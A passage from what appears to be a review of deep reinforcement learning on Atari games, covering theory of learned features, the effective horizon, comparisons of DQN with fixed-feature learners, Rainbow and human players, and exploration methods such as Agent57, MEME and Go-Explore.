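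Extra predictions can help because one feature is enough to represent a single value function. When the collection contains more independent value functions than the network has features, the features have to represent what those functions have in common. In Breakout, for instance, two screens may lead to the same number of points while the ball is in different places. A second prediction, such as how soon the ball will reach the left wall, would force the features to distinguish them. Bellemare and colleagues also derive a performance guarantee for least-squares policy iteration, a method with fixed features and a linear output. The guarantee holds for features that minimise $L(\phi)$, but not for features fitted to a single value function.

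The theory assumes finitely many states, gives them all equal weight and allows any mapping from states to features. Atari meets only the first condition. An agent visits a tiny part of the possible states, and a convolutional network cannot turn pixels into a value in one step. An earlier layer may have to represent a ball's position before a later layer can compute $V(s)$. The trivial solution could therefore occur in the last hidden layer, but how much the convolutional encoder learns remains an open question. Bellemare and colleagues tested their method only in a four-room grid.

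### Good features do not guarantee fast learning

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) prove in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that better features would not remove the problem in the worst case, contrary to what the theory so far suggests. They were partly motivated by the millions of samples that DQN needs on Atari. In their setting, the agent is given its features and only has to learn how to use them.

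Let $H$ be the number of steps in an episode, $d$ the number of features and 1 the highest possible total reward. Du and colleagues construct problems in which a linear function of the features approximates the action values of every policy with an error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$, yet any agent needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with $H$. They also show that an agent may need exponentially many episodes even without approximation error, when a linear function of the features picks out the best action in every state by a clear margin. With an expert's example actions, an agent could learn efficiently from the same features.

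These results hold in deterministic systems and even when the agent knows in advance where each action leads. The unknown reward alone makes the problem hard, so Du and colleagues attribute the difficulty to a mismatch of distributions rather than to exploration in the usual sense. The mismatch arises because the agent doesn't know which states it should learn to predict accurately.

Without sticky actions, Atari games are deterministic too, but they may not share the worst-case arrangement of rewards. Du and colleagues show that almost any set of features has some hard problem, not that Breakout is one of them. The error threshold is also loose at DQN's size. With 512 features and an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma) = 100$ steps, $\sqrt{H/d}$ is about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. This figure is rough because the theorem leaves out a constant, but few people would call features with errors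 that large good. Du and colleagues also cite an earlier proof by Wen and Van Roy that an agent can learn efficiently in a deterministic system when the optimal action values are an exact linear function of the features.

Poor features are only one possible reason for slow learning. An agent with an excellent encoder could still need a great deal of play, though worst-case results do not show how often this happens in real games.

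### Predicting difficulty from the structure of a game

In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property of individual games that predicts how much play an agent needs. They started from an algorithm called GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). At each step of the game, GORP tries every sequence of the next $k$ actions. It follows each sequence with random play to the end of the episode, repeats this $m$ times and averages the total rewards. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average and moves on to the next step.

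With $A$ actions and episodes of $T$ steps, GORP uses $T^2 A^k m$ steps of play. Laidlaw and colleagues rewrite this as

$$T^2 A^{H}, \qquad H = k + \log_A m$$

and call the smallest $H$ that finds an optimal policy at least half the time the effective horizon. It replaces the full length $T$ in the exponent of the worst-case bound, which is roughly $T A^T/2$. Their examples show how much depends on the arrangement of the rewards:

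| Game | When rewards arrive | Effective horizon |
|---|---|---|
| One winning sequence | 1 point, only after $T$ correct actions in a row | About $T$ |
| Dense reward | 1 point for each correct action | Short, almost independent of $T$ |
| Delayed reward | The same points, all paid at the end | Equally short |
| Freeway, first 50 steps | As in the Atari game | At most 10.2 |

The first and third games both give a reward at most once per episode, yet the first is nearly impossible when episodes are long, and the third is easy. In the third game, where the reward is delayed, random play earns more on average after a good first action than after a bad one, so the agent can detect the difference in a modest number of trials. In the first game, random play almost never earns anything. Reward frequency alone is therefore a poor guide to difficulty, and so is a bit count based on it.

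For the opening of Freeway, a game with three actions, the worst-case bound is about $10^{25}$ steps. The effective-horizon bound is about 184 million, and DQN needed fewer than 1.5 million.

To test the effective horizon, Laidlaw and colleagues listed every state of 155 deterministic environments, including shortened versions of 67 Atari games. In about two thirds of these, an agent could play optimally by always choosing the action with the highest average return when followed by random play. DQN found an optimal policy in 117 environments within five million steps. Among those, the rank correlation between the effective-horizon bound and the amount of play DQN needed was 0.74, compared with 0.15 for the worst-case bound. The effective horizon also predicted whether DQN would succeed with 86% accuracy, compared with 75% for always guessing success. It was less reliable for predicting the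 effect of changes to the reward. When intermediate rewards were added to small grid worlds, its correlation with the change in the amount of play DQN needed was 0.35, compared with 0.70 for an older measure.

The effective horizon contains no term for the encoder, so its success suggests that the arrangement of rewards explains much of why some games take longer to learn than others. But training the encoder could still be slow. If it made every game take ten times longer, the ranking of games, and hence the correlation, would stay the same. The typical bound was also off by a factor of 67 for DQN, so other factors may matter too.

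The proofs require deterministic games, and the episodes in the data set last only 10 to 200 steps. Full Atari games are too large for the calculation, so Laidlaw and colleagues could only compare GORP's scores on them with those of DQN and PPO, another widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm. GORP beat both in two of seven games and only one of them in three others. But GORP memorises a fixed sequence of actions in a deterministic game and needs no encoder, so its results show how well an agent can play those games without learning to interpret images.

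Sticky actions remove that shortcut. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) introduces SQIRL, which replaces GORP's averages with a neural network that predicts returns from the screen. SQIRL collects data through random exploration and then applies a few steps of Q-learning. On sticky-action versions of the same 155 environments, SQIRL solved 69, DQN 76 and GORP 26. SQIRL never succeeded where both DQN and PPO failed. In six full-length Atari games, it beat both in three and lost to both in two.

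SQIRL's guarantee depends on the network through a factor $D$, which multiplies the effective-horizon term in the bound. $D$ measures how many samples the network needs to predict values accurately on the kind of data it trained on, including the samples needed to learn an encoder from reward. The theorem assumes that this number is manageable, and the experiments support the assumption for many short games, but neither separates the encoder's share from the rest of $D$.

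In *Lifting the Veil*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) offer a reason why deep networks might predict values well. They consider rewards that are spatially sparse (non-zero only in small regions of the state space) and piecewise smooth. They argue that the optimal action values inherit these properties, and prove that deep networks approximate such functions better than linear models or shallow networks of similar capacity. In their account, sparse reward therefore favours depth, provided the agent has enough data. In their experiments on a supply-chain game and a simulated recommender system, depth helped with large data sets but not with small ones, and did not help much when the reward was badly specified.

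Clipped Atari rewards are loosely sparse, since points tend to come from particular events. The other assumptions fit DQNs less well. Lin and colleagues analyse decisions over a fixed number of stages and assume independent episodes from one unchanging distribution, while a DQN generates its own data with a policy that keeps changing. With a discount factor of 0.99, each reward also affects action values many steps earlier, so these values may not be sparse even where the rewards are. The theorem also applies to networks that already have examples of reward, which an agent in Montezuma's Revenge may not obtain.

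### The "reward is enough" hypothesis

In *Reward is enough*, the broadest defence of reward, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) propose that every ability that counts as intelligence serves the single goal of collecting as much reward as possible. They argue that an agent in a rich environment cannot collect much reward without abilities such as perception, memory and planning, so a good enough learner will acquire them. One of their examples is Atari, where agents that maximise the score have learned aspects of object recognition, localisation, navigation and motor control, as each game required.

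No theorem supports this conjecture, and critics have disputed it. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it so vague that it is almost meaningless, and objects that Silver and colleagues repeat the claim instead of offering specific evidence. *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that reward maximisation neither explains the observed abilities nor provides a useful framework for studying them. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) disputes that a single number is the right form of reward for general intelligence.

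Other work asks whether rewards can express every goal. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward function if the reward may depend only on the agent's most recent experience. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) separates this question from whether maximising reward produces intelligence. The limits on what rewards can express matter little for Atari, where the score defines the task, although clipping rewards changes the task slightly.

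Silver and colleagues' claim is also compatible with most of LeCun's. They explicitly offer no guarantee of sample efficiency and accept that learning speed depends on the environment, the algorithm and its built-in biases. They answer the question of whether reward is too impoverished a signal by pointing to bootstrapping, in which value estimates provide "rich secondary signals" for further learning. They also allow an agent to predict its observations, or features of them, if that helps it collect more reward later. Their hypothesis makes reward the agent's only goal but leaves the designer free to train the encoder on something else.

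## How much play a deep Q-network needs

The best evidence on how much play a DQN needs comes from comparing it with learners that start with something it lacks: a linear learner given good features, a later version of DQN that makes better use of the same rewards, and a human player with years of experience of the world.

### Learned features against fixed ones

In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2016) tried to work out which parts of DQN's success came from the design of its network. They built three of the network's biases into yes-or-no features for a linear learner: a pattern can matter wherever it appears on the screen, small patches of pixels often form objects, and comparing recent screens reveals movement.

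Their program first groups neighbouring pixels of the same colour into blobs. Most features then record whether two blobs of given colours lie at a given distance and direction from each other, either on the current screen or between the current screen and the one five frames earlier. For example, one feature might record whether a yellow blob is just below a red one, anywhere on the screen. The full set, called Blob-PROST (for "pairwise relative offsets in space and time"), has 114.7 million possible features, though most never occur.

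Earlier linear learners lost Pong by about 19 points. Adding features for relative position, without blobs or movement, was enough to win it by about five on average. The full set of features came close to DQN. Liang and colleagues ran it 24 times on each of 49 games, and the median run beat DQN's single published score in 21 of them. They concluded that the general form of DQN's features may matter more than the specific features it learns for each game.

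Machado and colleagues then ran both learners under the same conditions on 60 games, with sticky actions and no marker for lost lives. They recorded the average score over the last 100 episodes at four points in training. DQN was ahead in fewer than 20% of the games after 10 million frames, or 46 hours of play, by their account; their published averages give 12 of 60, right on that mark. By 100 million frames the two learners were about level. Five games show how varied the curves are:

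| Game | Learner | 10M frames | 50M | 100M | 200M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Blob-PROST | 1.8 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| | DQN | −15.9 | 12.2 | 15.2 | 15.1 |
| Q*bert | Blob-PROST | 3,536 | 4,606 | 5,932 | 6,993 |
| | DQN | 675 | 3,142 | 7,585 | 9,876 |
| Star Gunner | Blob-PROST | 1,002 | 1,014 | 1,058 | 1,108 |
| | DQN | 603 | 1,492 | 11,591 | 39,270 |
| Breakout | Blob-PROST | 12.3 | 16.8 | 18.6 | 20.2 |
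| | DQN | 14.2 | 75.1 | 57.9 | 35.1 |
| Frostbite | Blob-PROST | 1,375 | 2,471 | 2,815 | 3,207 |
| | DQN | 242 | 293 | 274 | 280 |

In Pong and Q*bert, DQN starts far behind the fixed features but later overtakes them. In Star Gunner, the score with fixed features hardly improves after early training, while DQN ends with 35 times as many points. Learning features can clearly be worth the extra play, though it brings almost no benefit in Frostbite.

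Machado and colleagues attribute DQN's slow start partly to the need to learn a representation. This is plausible, and exploration is an unlikely alternative explanation, since DQN and the linear learner both used epsilon-greedy exploration and settled at 1% random moves. But some of the early gap may come from other differences between the two. The linear learner used Sarsa(λ), which passes each reward back along the whole recent sequence of actions. With the settings used here, an action ten decisions before a reward still receives about 32% of the correction. A standard DQN passes a reward back only one step at a time. The linear learner also updated after every decision and distinguished 128 colours, while DQN updated after every fourth decision and received grey images.

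### Gains in the second half of training

DQN scored highest at the end of training, after 200 million frames, in only 35 of the 60 games. Its score at 200 million frames was significantly better than at 100 million in 18 games, although the extra 100 million frames amount to 19 days of play per game. The linear learner scored highest at the end of training in 50 games.

Machado and colleagues caution that five DQN runs per game may be too few for their statistical test to detect real improvements. Small samples can also make scores appear to decline. DQN's score in Breakout fell from 57.9 to 35.1, but the standard deviation across the five final runs was 22.6, and DQN showed no statistically significant drop in any game. Averages of five runs also fluctuate more than averages of 24, which alone would make DQN's best score come before the end of training more often.

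The linear learner also showed diminishing returns. Even with 24 runs, it improved significantly over the same period in only 22 games. It had no encoder to train, so a poorly trained encoder cannot be the general reason why scores level off.

### What Rainbow saved without a new signal

The Rainbow agent kept DQN's convolutional layers and clipped score, and still learned only from reward. It added six changes:

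- Double Q-learning, the change behind Double DQN, reduces overestimation.
- Prioritised replay draws transitions with large prediction errors more often than those the network already predicts well.
- A dueling network estimates the value of the state and the relative advantage of each action in separate branches, then combines them.
- Multi-step targets add up the next three rewards before using the network's own estimate of the rest.
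- Distributional learning predicts the probabilities of 51 possible returns, from −10 to 10, instead of one average.
- Noisy layers add random noise of learned strength to the dense layers, which replaces epsilon-greedy exploration.

*Rainbow* reports that its agent matched DQN's final median score across 57 games after 7 million frames. That is about 32 hours of play, roughly 29 times less than DQN's 38 days. At the end of training, the Rainbow agent's median score was 223% of the human reference, compared with 79% for DQN. Both percentages come from the best network saved during training, in games without sticky actions. Some of the reduction in play came from different settings, including another optimiser and an earlier start to learning.

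The score therefore provides enough information over the 200 million frames that a DQN needs to reach that median, and the DQN is far from any limit that the bit counts set.

The Rainbow team removed changes one at a time to see which mattered. Removing prioritised replay or multi-step targets hurt performance most and slowed early learning. The full agent did better than either reduced version in 53 of the 57 games. Removing distributional learning made no visible difference for the first 40 million frames, after which the reduced agent fell behind. This is a little surprising if the main problem is that a single value gives the encoder too little to predict, because with a distribution it has 51 numbers to predict per action. But all 51 describe the same future rewards, so they may add less variety than their number suggests.

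The two most important changes affect how the agent uses rewards it has already found. The encoder may still be a cause, since its gradient comes from the same targets. With three-step targets, one reward directly enters the targets of three stored transitions instead of one, so the encoder also receives more informative errors. Retuning can bring further gains. *CURL* (2020) describes a version of Rainbow for the 100,000-step budget as essentially an improved set of hyperparameters.

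### People learning Atari games

Thirty-two hours is still a long time by human standards. The best-known comparison uses Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must then reach it before time runs out. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) reports that after its full 38 days of play, DQN reached less than 10% of the professional tester's score after two hours of practice. A later variant with prioritised replay reached 83% of the tester's score, but it was below 3.5% after two hours, around 19% after 116 hours and around 46% after 231 hours.

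Two of the authors then tried the game, each after watching about two minutes of expert play on YouTube. After roughly five minutes of practice they scored 3,520 and 4,060 points, and within 20 minutes they reached 7,810 and 6,710. The tester's average was 4,335. The trial was informal, and both players had a professional interest in the game. Frostbite was also one of DQN's worst games, so the gap is larger than it would be in Pong.

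Tsividis, Pouncy and colleagues (2017), in *Human Learning in Atari*, recruited 127 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one unfamiliar game for at least 15 minutes, knowing only which keys to use. The games were Frostbite and Venture, in which people outperform a fully trained Double DQN, and Amidar and Star Gunner, in which the network does better. In all four, people took only a few minutes to pass the score the network reached after 25 million frames, or 115 hours of play. In every game except Amidar, they reached the professional tester's level within the 15 minutes. The paper plots each player's best score so far, which overstates human performance because one lucky game raises the curve permanently.

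Tsividis and colleagues call the comparison with the network's early scores unfair, because a person already has a working visual system and the network has to learn one. They therefore also compared rates of improvement starting from equal scores. Judging by the Frostbite figures from Lake and colleagues, a head start in vision would probably not be enough for the network to learn as fast as a person. At 19% of the tester's score, the agent with prioritised replay must already have had some useful features, yet it took another 115 hours to reach 46%.

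### What prior knowledge is worth

Tsividis and colleagues also tested which kinds of knowledge help people in Frostbite. They blurred the birds, fish and other creatures for one group, gave another the original instruction manual, and showed a third a video of a competent player lasting about a minute and a half. Average scores in the first game were:

| Condition | Players | First-game score |
|---|---|---|
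| Normal | 71 | 356 |
| Blurred objects | 63 | 417 |
| Watched a player | 72 | 1,144 |
| Read the manual | 72 | 1,848 |

Blurring made no significant difference. Knowing what a bird is doesn't help much in a game where birds push people around. The manual, which mostly described the goal of the game and the role of each object, raised the score fivefold. A better encoder would not supply that information, so the player would still have to find out what the objects are for.

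Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran a more detailed test in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They built a platform game in which the player has to fetch a key and reach a door, with no reward until the end. They then redrew the game to hide different visual cues, keeping the layout and the shortest solution the same. A separate group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

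| Change to the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders need an unusual key sequence | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace recognisable objects | 4.3 |
| Textured background hides platforms and ladders | 4.7 |
| Dangerous things look attractive, and useful things look dangerous | 6.1 |
| Platforms and ladders all look different from one another | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 |
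| All the visual cues above are hidden together | 20 |

General knowledge mattered more than specific knowledge. People lost more time when they could not tell where the objects were, or could not assume that things that look alike behave alike, than when they could not recognise a key. The Frostbite result for blurred objects fits this, because the blurred creatures still stood out from the background. The 20-minute average is probably too low, since many players gave up on that version and the researchers capped play at 30 minutes.

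Dubey and colleagues trained an agent on smaller versions of the game to check whether the redrawn games might just have been harder to see. Standard reinforcement learning had not come close to solving even the small game after 10 million steps, so they added an intrinsic reward for outcomes that the agent failed to predict. Hiding what objects were, where they were or which surfaces could support the player made no significant difference to this agent. It took nearly twice as long when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because convolutional layers are built to process similar patterns in similar ways. This seems to be the only kind of prior knowledge on the list that a DQN also has from the start.

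Hiding the visual cues slowed people about 11-fold, but they were still far faster than the agent. In the simplest version of the game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, or a minute of play, while the agent needed about 4 million. At the same pace, a person playing a larger game for 20 minutes would make 60,000 key presses. People without the visual cues still knew about gravity and arrow keys, remembered what they had just tried, and expected the game to have a goal.

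Prior knowledge can also mislead. In a small game with a visible princess and hidden rewards, 30 people walked straight to the princess, which ended the game. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### Newer comparisons with unfamiliar games

Because some people have played Atari games before, several recent studies use new games. In *Language and Experience* (2025), median participants solved nine of ten new games within ten lives, while a Double DQN solved no levels within the same limit. *Reason to Play* (Csaba, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used grid games in which every object was a coloured square, so appearance gave no clue to function. Thirty-two people, given 60 seconds per level, solved 75% of the levels. A Double DQN solved 28% after 100,000 training updates per level and a search through 256 combinations of settings for each game.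 It needed orders of magnitude more steps than people before its first win.

Comparing the Double DQN with the other learners in the same study helps narrow down what it lacked. EfficientZeroV2, which learns to predict the effects of its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead, also needed orders of magnitude more steps than people to win for the first time. Once it had learned a level, it repeated the win in a median of 40 steps, close to the human 32, while the Double DQN took 189. A program with a built-in vocabulary of possible game rules and the best large reasoning models, which are language models that write out their reasoning before each move, needed a number of steps much closer to the human one for their first wins. The program solved 64% of the levels, and one of the reasoning models solved 65%. The reasoning models had no training on these games, but they read the positions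 of objects as text, so they did not have to learn to see. The solve rates are only roughly comparable because people moved on after a minute, whereas the reasoning models had to win twice to advance.

*PlayTrain* (2026) measures how much training an agent needs to match what people score on average in 100 seconds. PPO or IMPALA, two standard algorithms, reached that average on six of eight games. PPO took a million steps on a version of Flappy Bird, which IMPALA did not learn. IMPALA took 81 million steps on CoinRun, a platform game on which PPO did not reach the human average. The amount of play needed therefore depends heavily on the algorithm, even for the same game and target score.

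### Why hours of play are an unequal measure

A reviewer of the Frostbite comparison objected that people and DQN are solving different tasks, since a person brings years of related experience. Lake and colleagues agreed, and argued that machines should face the human version of the task. The objection is still serious when the comparison is used to measure how good a training signal reward is, because a person's two hours of play don't include everything they learned before. A person also learns from more than the score, by reading the screen, guessing the goal and noticing what kills the character. The network has some offsetting advantages, such as replaying each transition about eight times.

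People and deep Q-networks also learn different skills. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, 128 people each practised one of 15 Atari games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a modified and usually easier version. Agents trained on 200 million frames, including DQN, lost much of their score on such versions, while people generally adapted. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, and agents learn to use the paddle's position to infer where the ball is. They do worse when the opponent stands still, even though this makes the game easier. Training on the score alone doesn't teach agents to track the ball rather than the paddle as long as both predict the same points.

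### Slow curves and their causes

A learning curve plots score against the amount of play, and it can rise slowly for many reasons. The encoder may fail to separate the ball from the background, the agent may seldom reach the next reward, or the training targets may pass reward information back to earlier states too slowly. DQN occasionally scores in Montezuma's Revenge but does not learn to do so consistently, so its failure there cannot be due only to never finding a reward. The curve does not distinguish poor features from poor use of the replay memory. Liang and colleagues proposed both as reasons for DQN's trouble with sparse rewards. They suggested that the gradients may be too small to train features and policy together, and that random sampling from the memory may miss the few transitions that matter.

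Comparing two learning curves is more informative when the agents differ in only one part. Rainbow's ablations, which remove one component at a time, are strong evidence that much of DQN's slowness comes from how it replays experience and passes rewards back to earlier steps. In the comparisons with Blob-PROST and with people, too much differs besides the features to isolate their effect.

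## Where scores stop, game by game

DQN still scores zero in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, and in several other games its final score is close to that of random play. These failures have different causes, which a table of scores doesn't show, and a better encoder would not fix all of them.

### Missing, negative and delayed rewards

Machado and colleagues published scores after 200 million frames for DQN and for the linear learner with fixed Blob-PROST features. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) lists random and human scores for the same games.

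| Game | Main obstacle | Random | Human | DQN | Fixed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Reward is hard to find | 0 | 4,753 | 0 | 574 |
| Private Eye | Reward is hard to find | 25 | 69,571 | 3,968 | 44 |
| Venture | Reward is hard to find | 0 | 1,188 | 3 | 139 |
| Pitfall! | Early rewards are mostly negative | −229 | 6,464 | −21 | 0 |
| Tennis | Early rewards are mostly negative | −23.8 | −8.3 | −23.9 | −0.1 |
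| Skiing | Reward comes long after the action | −17,098 | −4,337 | −12,447 | −29,940 |
| Solaris | Reward comes long after the action | 1,236 | 12,327 | 1,210 | 807 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Venture, an agent may need hundreds of actions before its first positive reward. In Private Eye, the standard deviation of DQN's scores across five runs was 5,541, larger than the average score, so one or two runs must have found large rewards while the others found almost none.

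Pitfall! is different because an agent that moves at random soon meets rewards, most of them negative. Machado and colleagues point out that many simple agents then learn to stay put. The linear learner ended with a score of exactly zero. The learning itself works, since standing still scores better than moving at random, but an agent that stands still never reaches the treasure.

In Tennis, the linear learner also avoided nearly all losses, but DQN lost about 24 points per episode, as many as a random player. DQN received plenty of non-zero rewards, so a lack of reward cannot explain this result. Machado and colleagues list Tennis among the games that may need either better exploration or better features.

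In Skiing, the player must pass through a series of gates as fast as possible, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the finishing time. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues explain that the reward comes only at the end, so the agent must connect a gate it missed early with a penalty at the finish. With a discount factor of 0.99, that penalty has little effect on the estimated value of early actions. Clipping makes learning harder still, because the final reward becomes −1 whether the agent misses every gate or none.

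### One key in 500 episodes

The first reward in Montezuma's Revenge is a key worth 100 points. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, estimate that reaching it takes about 70 decisions. Machado and colleagues' learning curve shows that DQN occasionally reaches the key but doesn't learn to repeat this. After 10 million frames, their five runs averaged 0.2 points per episode over the last 100 episodes, with a standard deviation of 0.4. Those figures fit a total of one key in 500 episodes, collected by one run and never by the other four.

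An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, however good its update rule is, but DQN had a reward in its replay memory and failed to use it. The standard settings may explain why. DQN samples an average transition about eight times, roughly once every 125,000 steps, before newer play overwrites it. The value of the key moves back one decision only when DQN samples the preceding transition after the target network has been updated with the latest change. At that rate, the value from a single success would spread back about eight decisions out of 70 before the success left the memory. This estimate is rough. Shared weights can carry the value further between similar screens, but each update corrects only a small part of the error.

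The linear learner explored in the same way as DQN and averaged 574 points, so random exploration finds the key often enough for some learners to learn from it. This comparison doesn't separate the effects of the linear learner's ready-made features and its faster way of passing rewards back. Machado and colleagues suspect that DQN does worse in such games because it has to learn a representation. They think the linear learner stopped improving because its exploration found no further rewards.

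Reusing rare rewards more often does not solve the problem by itself. Rainbow replays surprising transitions more often and uses three-step targets, but it averaged only 40 points after 200 million frames in the runs that Lintunen and Machado cite.

### Rewards for unfamiliar screens

If missing reward is what keeps these scores low, an agent that explores better should break through even when its encoder still learns from the score. Intrinsic rewards make this testable. The oldest kind is a count-based bonus, which typically takes the form

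$$r^{i}(s) = \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The hundredth visit earns a tenth as much as the first. Whole Atari screens rarely repeat exactly, so almost every count would be one. Researchers therefore estimate how often the agent has seen similar screens. By 2017 this had produced a success in Montezuma's Revenge but, according to Machado and colleagues, no meaningful progress in Pitfall!.

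Random network distillation replaces the count with a prediction error. One network, $g$, has random weights that never change. A second network, $\hat g$, learns to reproduce its output on the screens the agent has seen. Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level Atari 200x faster*, give the error as

$$\text{err}(x) = \lVert \hat g(x) - g(x) \rVert^2$$

and divide it by its running standard deviation to get the reward. The error is small for familiar screens and usually large for new ones. The outputs of $g$ mean nothing in themselves. They only give $\hat g$ something to learn, so that its mistakes reveal which screens are new.

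Both bonuses reward the agent only after it has reached a state, so they encourage it to return but give it no reason to go there the first time. *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White, 2026) describes this weakness and proposes an alternative, which trains several networks to predict randomly generated value functions and adds the largest prediction error to each action's value. Untried actions tend to have large errors, which makes them attractive before the agent first takes them. This agent beat random network distillation on several classic exploration problems. Lyle and Rowland's random cumulants also gave a network random quantities to predict, but to shape its features rather than to guide its choice of action.

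Never Give Up (NGU), an agent from 2020, combines novelty within an episode with novelty over the whole of training. For the first, it compares the current screen with the ten most similar screens from the same episode:

$$r^{\text{episodic}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i K_i} + c}$$

Each $K_i$ is close to 1 if the two screens are nearly identical and close to 0 if they are very different, so the sum is roughly the number of similar screens. The constant $c$ keeps the reward finite. If four of the ten screens are nearly identical to the current one and the rest are very different, the reward is about one half. NGU then multiplies it by a factor between 1 and 5, which is higher when the screen is unusual for the whole training run, as measured by random network distillation.

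NGU compares screens by their features rather than their raw pixels. The features come from a network that learns to predict which action the agent took between two screens, so NGU largely ignores changes that the agent didn't cause. Its exploration therefore relies on a representation learned without the game score, although the score is still the measure of a good policy.

### Agent57 and the last three games

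Like NGU, Agent57 trains a family of 32 policies. Policy $j$ learns from the combined reward

$$r_j = r^{e} + \beta_j\, r^{i}$$

where $r^e$ is the extrinsic reward from the game and $r^i$ the intrinsic one. The weight $\beta_j$ runs from 0, for a policy that cares only about the score, to 0.3 for the most exploratory one. Discount factors run from 0.99 for exploratory policies to 0.9999 for those that pursue the score. NGU gives every policy the same amount of play. Agent57 adds a controller that picks one of the 32 before each episode, favouring those that have recently scored well in the game itself.

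Intrinsic reward can also lower scores. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues showed this in an empty room where picking up a coin earns one point and ends the episode. A policy that seeks new states learns to avoid the coin so it can keep exploring. When one network learned values for both this policy and a score-seeking one, the score-seeking policy did worse as the intrinsic reward grew. NGU had the same problem in Surround, where it played no better than random. Agent57 solves this by using one network to predict future points and another to predict future intrinsic reward.

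Agent57 is unusually informative about the encoder because the network that predicts points has its own convolutional layers, trained only by the game score. Intrinsic reward affects this network mainly by changing what the agent does, and therefore which screens and points the network learns from. The network also predicts points for 32 policies instead of one, which gives its features more to represent, so Agent57 is not a pure test of exploration.

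Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also ran a version with no intrinsic reward, called R2D2 (bandit). R2D2 is a descendant of DQN with a recurrent memory that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The bandit version varies its discount factor in the same way as Agent57 but learns only from the score. It beat the human reference in 54 of 57 games and fell short in three:

| Game | Human | R2D2 (bandit) | Agent57 |
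|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 4,753 | 3,000 | 9,352 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 0 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 40,700 | 79,716 |

This is strong evidence that missing or discouraging rewards limited scores in these three games. An encoder trained on points was good enough to beat the human reference score once exploration had supplied the right experience.

Among the other 54 games, R2D2 (bandit) averaged 431,072 points in Asteroids, where DQN scored 529, less than random play. It also passed the human reference in Skiing with −3,851. Both agents trained only on the score, so DQN's results in these games do not mark the limit of what an agent can learn from reward. However, R2D2 (bandit) had far more computing power and kept more information about the size of each reward than DQN, which clips rewards.

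Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference in all 57 games. It passed 51 of them within 5 billion frames but needed 78 billion, about 41 years of play at normal speed, to pass the last one, Skiing. The main difficulty in Skiing is the delay between early decisions and the penalty at the end. A discount factor close to 1 lets that penalty affect what the agent learns about early decisions, but it also makes returns vary more from run to run, so the agent needs more examples.

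More play does not always raise the score at which an agent stops improving. MuZero, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model, beat the human reference in 49 games after 200 million frames in one study and in 51 after 20 billion frames, a hundred times as many, in another. Even after the longer training, it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall!.

### Human level with a 200th of the play

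Kapturowski and colleagues built an agent, MEME, that beat the human reference in all 57 games with 390 million frames, or about 75 days of play, down from 78 billion frames. With sticky actions, it needed 505 million. MEME keeps Agent57's intrinsic rewards and family of policies.

Most of the changes help MEME extract more from the play it has:

- It computes targets with the current network instead of an older copy, so new information about rewards spreads faster. To keep this stable, it ignores updates that would push a prediction further from the older copy's once the two already differ by too much.
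- It passes rewards back over longer sequences of actions.
- It trains all 32 policies on every stretch of play, whichever policy produced it.
- It replays each piece of experience about six times.
- It uses a deeper encoder, which the predictions of points and of intrinsic reward share.

When Kapturowski and colleagues switched off these parts one at a time on eight games, performance suffered most when they went back to using the older copy for targets. They attribute this to information spreading more slowly, which the arithmetic for Montezuma's Revenge suggests is also the bottleneck for DQN. They also saw gains in most games after replacing Agent57's two separate losses with a combined one, but this doesn't show how much the shared encoder contributed.

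MEME beat the human reference in 54 games within 200 million frames, DQN's usual budget. It fell short in Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye, the same three games where R2D2 (bandit) fell short. Better use of experience and more varied training signals had been enough for the other games, but these three still needed more exploration. By one billion frames, MEME scored 12,437 in Montezuma's Revenge and 46,735 in Pitfall!, compared with 200 and 274 for Agent57.

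Kapturowski and colleagues chose MEME's settings using eight games, including Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Skiing and Solaris. The agent learned each game from scratch, but its designers had already adjusted it to some of the hardest ones, so the result is weaker evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar hard game.

Go-Explore, which Ecoffet and colleagues published in 2021, explores more directly. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there, so it doesn't have to rediscover the route by chance. To decide whether two screens show the same place, it shrinks them to coarse images. With sticky actions and 10 billion frames, it scored 43,791 in Montezuma's Revenge, more than four times MEME's 9,429 after one billion. Kapturowski and colleagues object that this shrinking is highly specific to Atari. Go-Explore shows how much an agent gains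 from reaching the right places, but not how it could learn to recognise them by itself.

### Wayfarer's options

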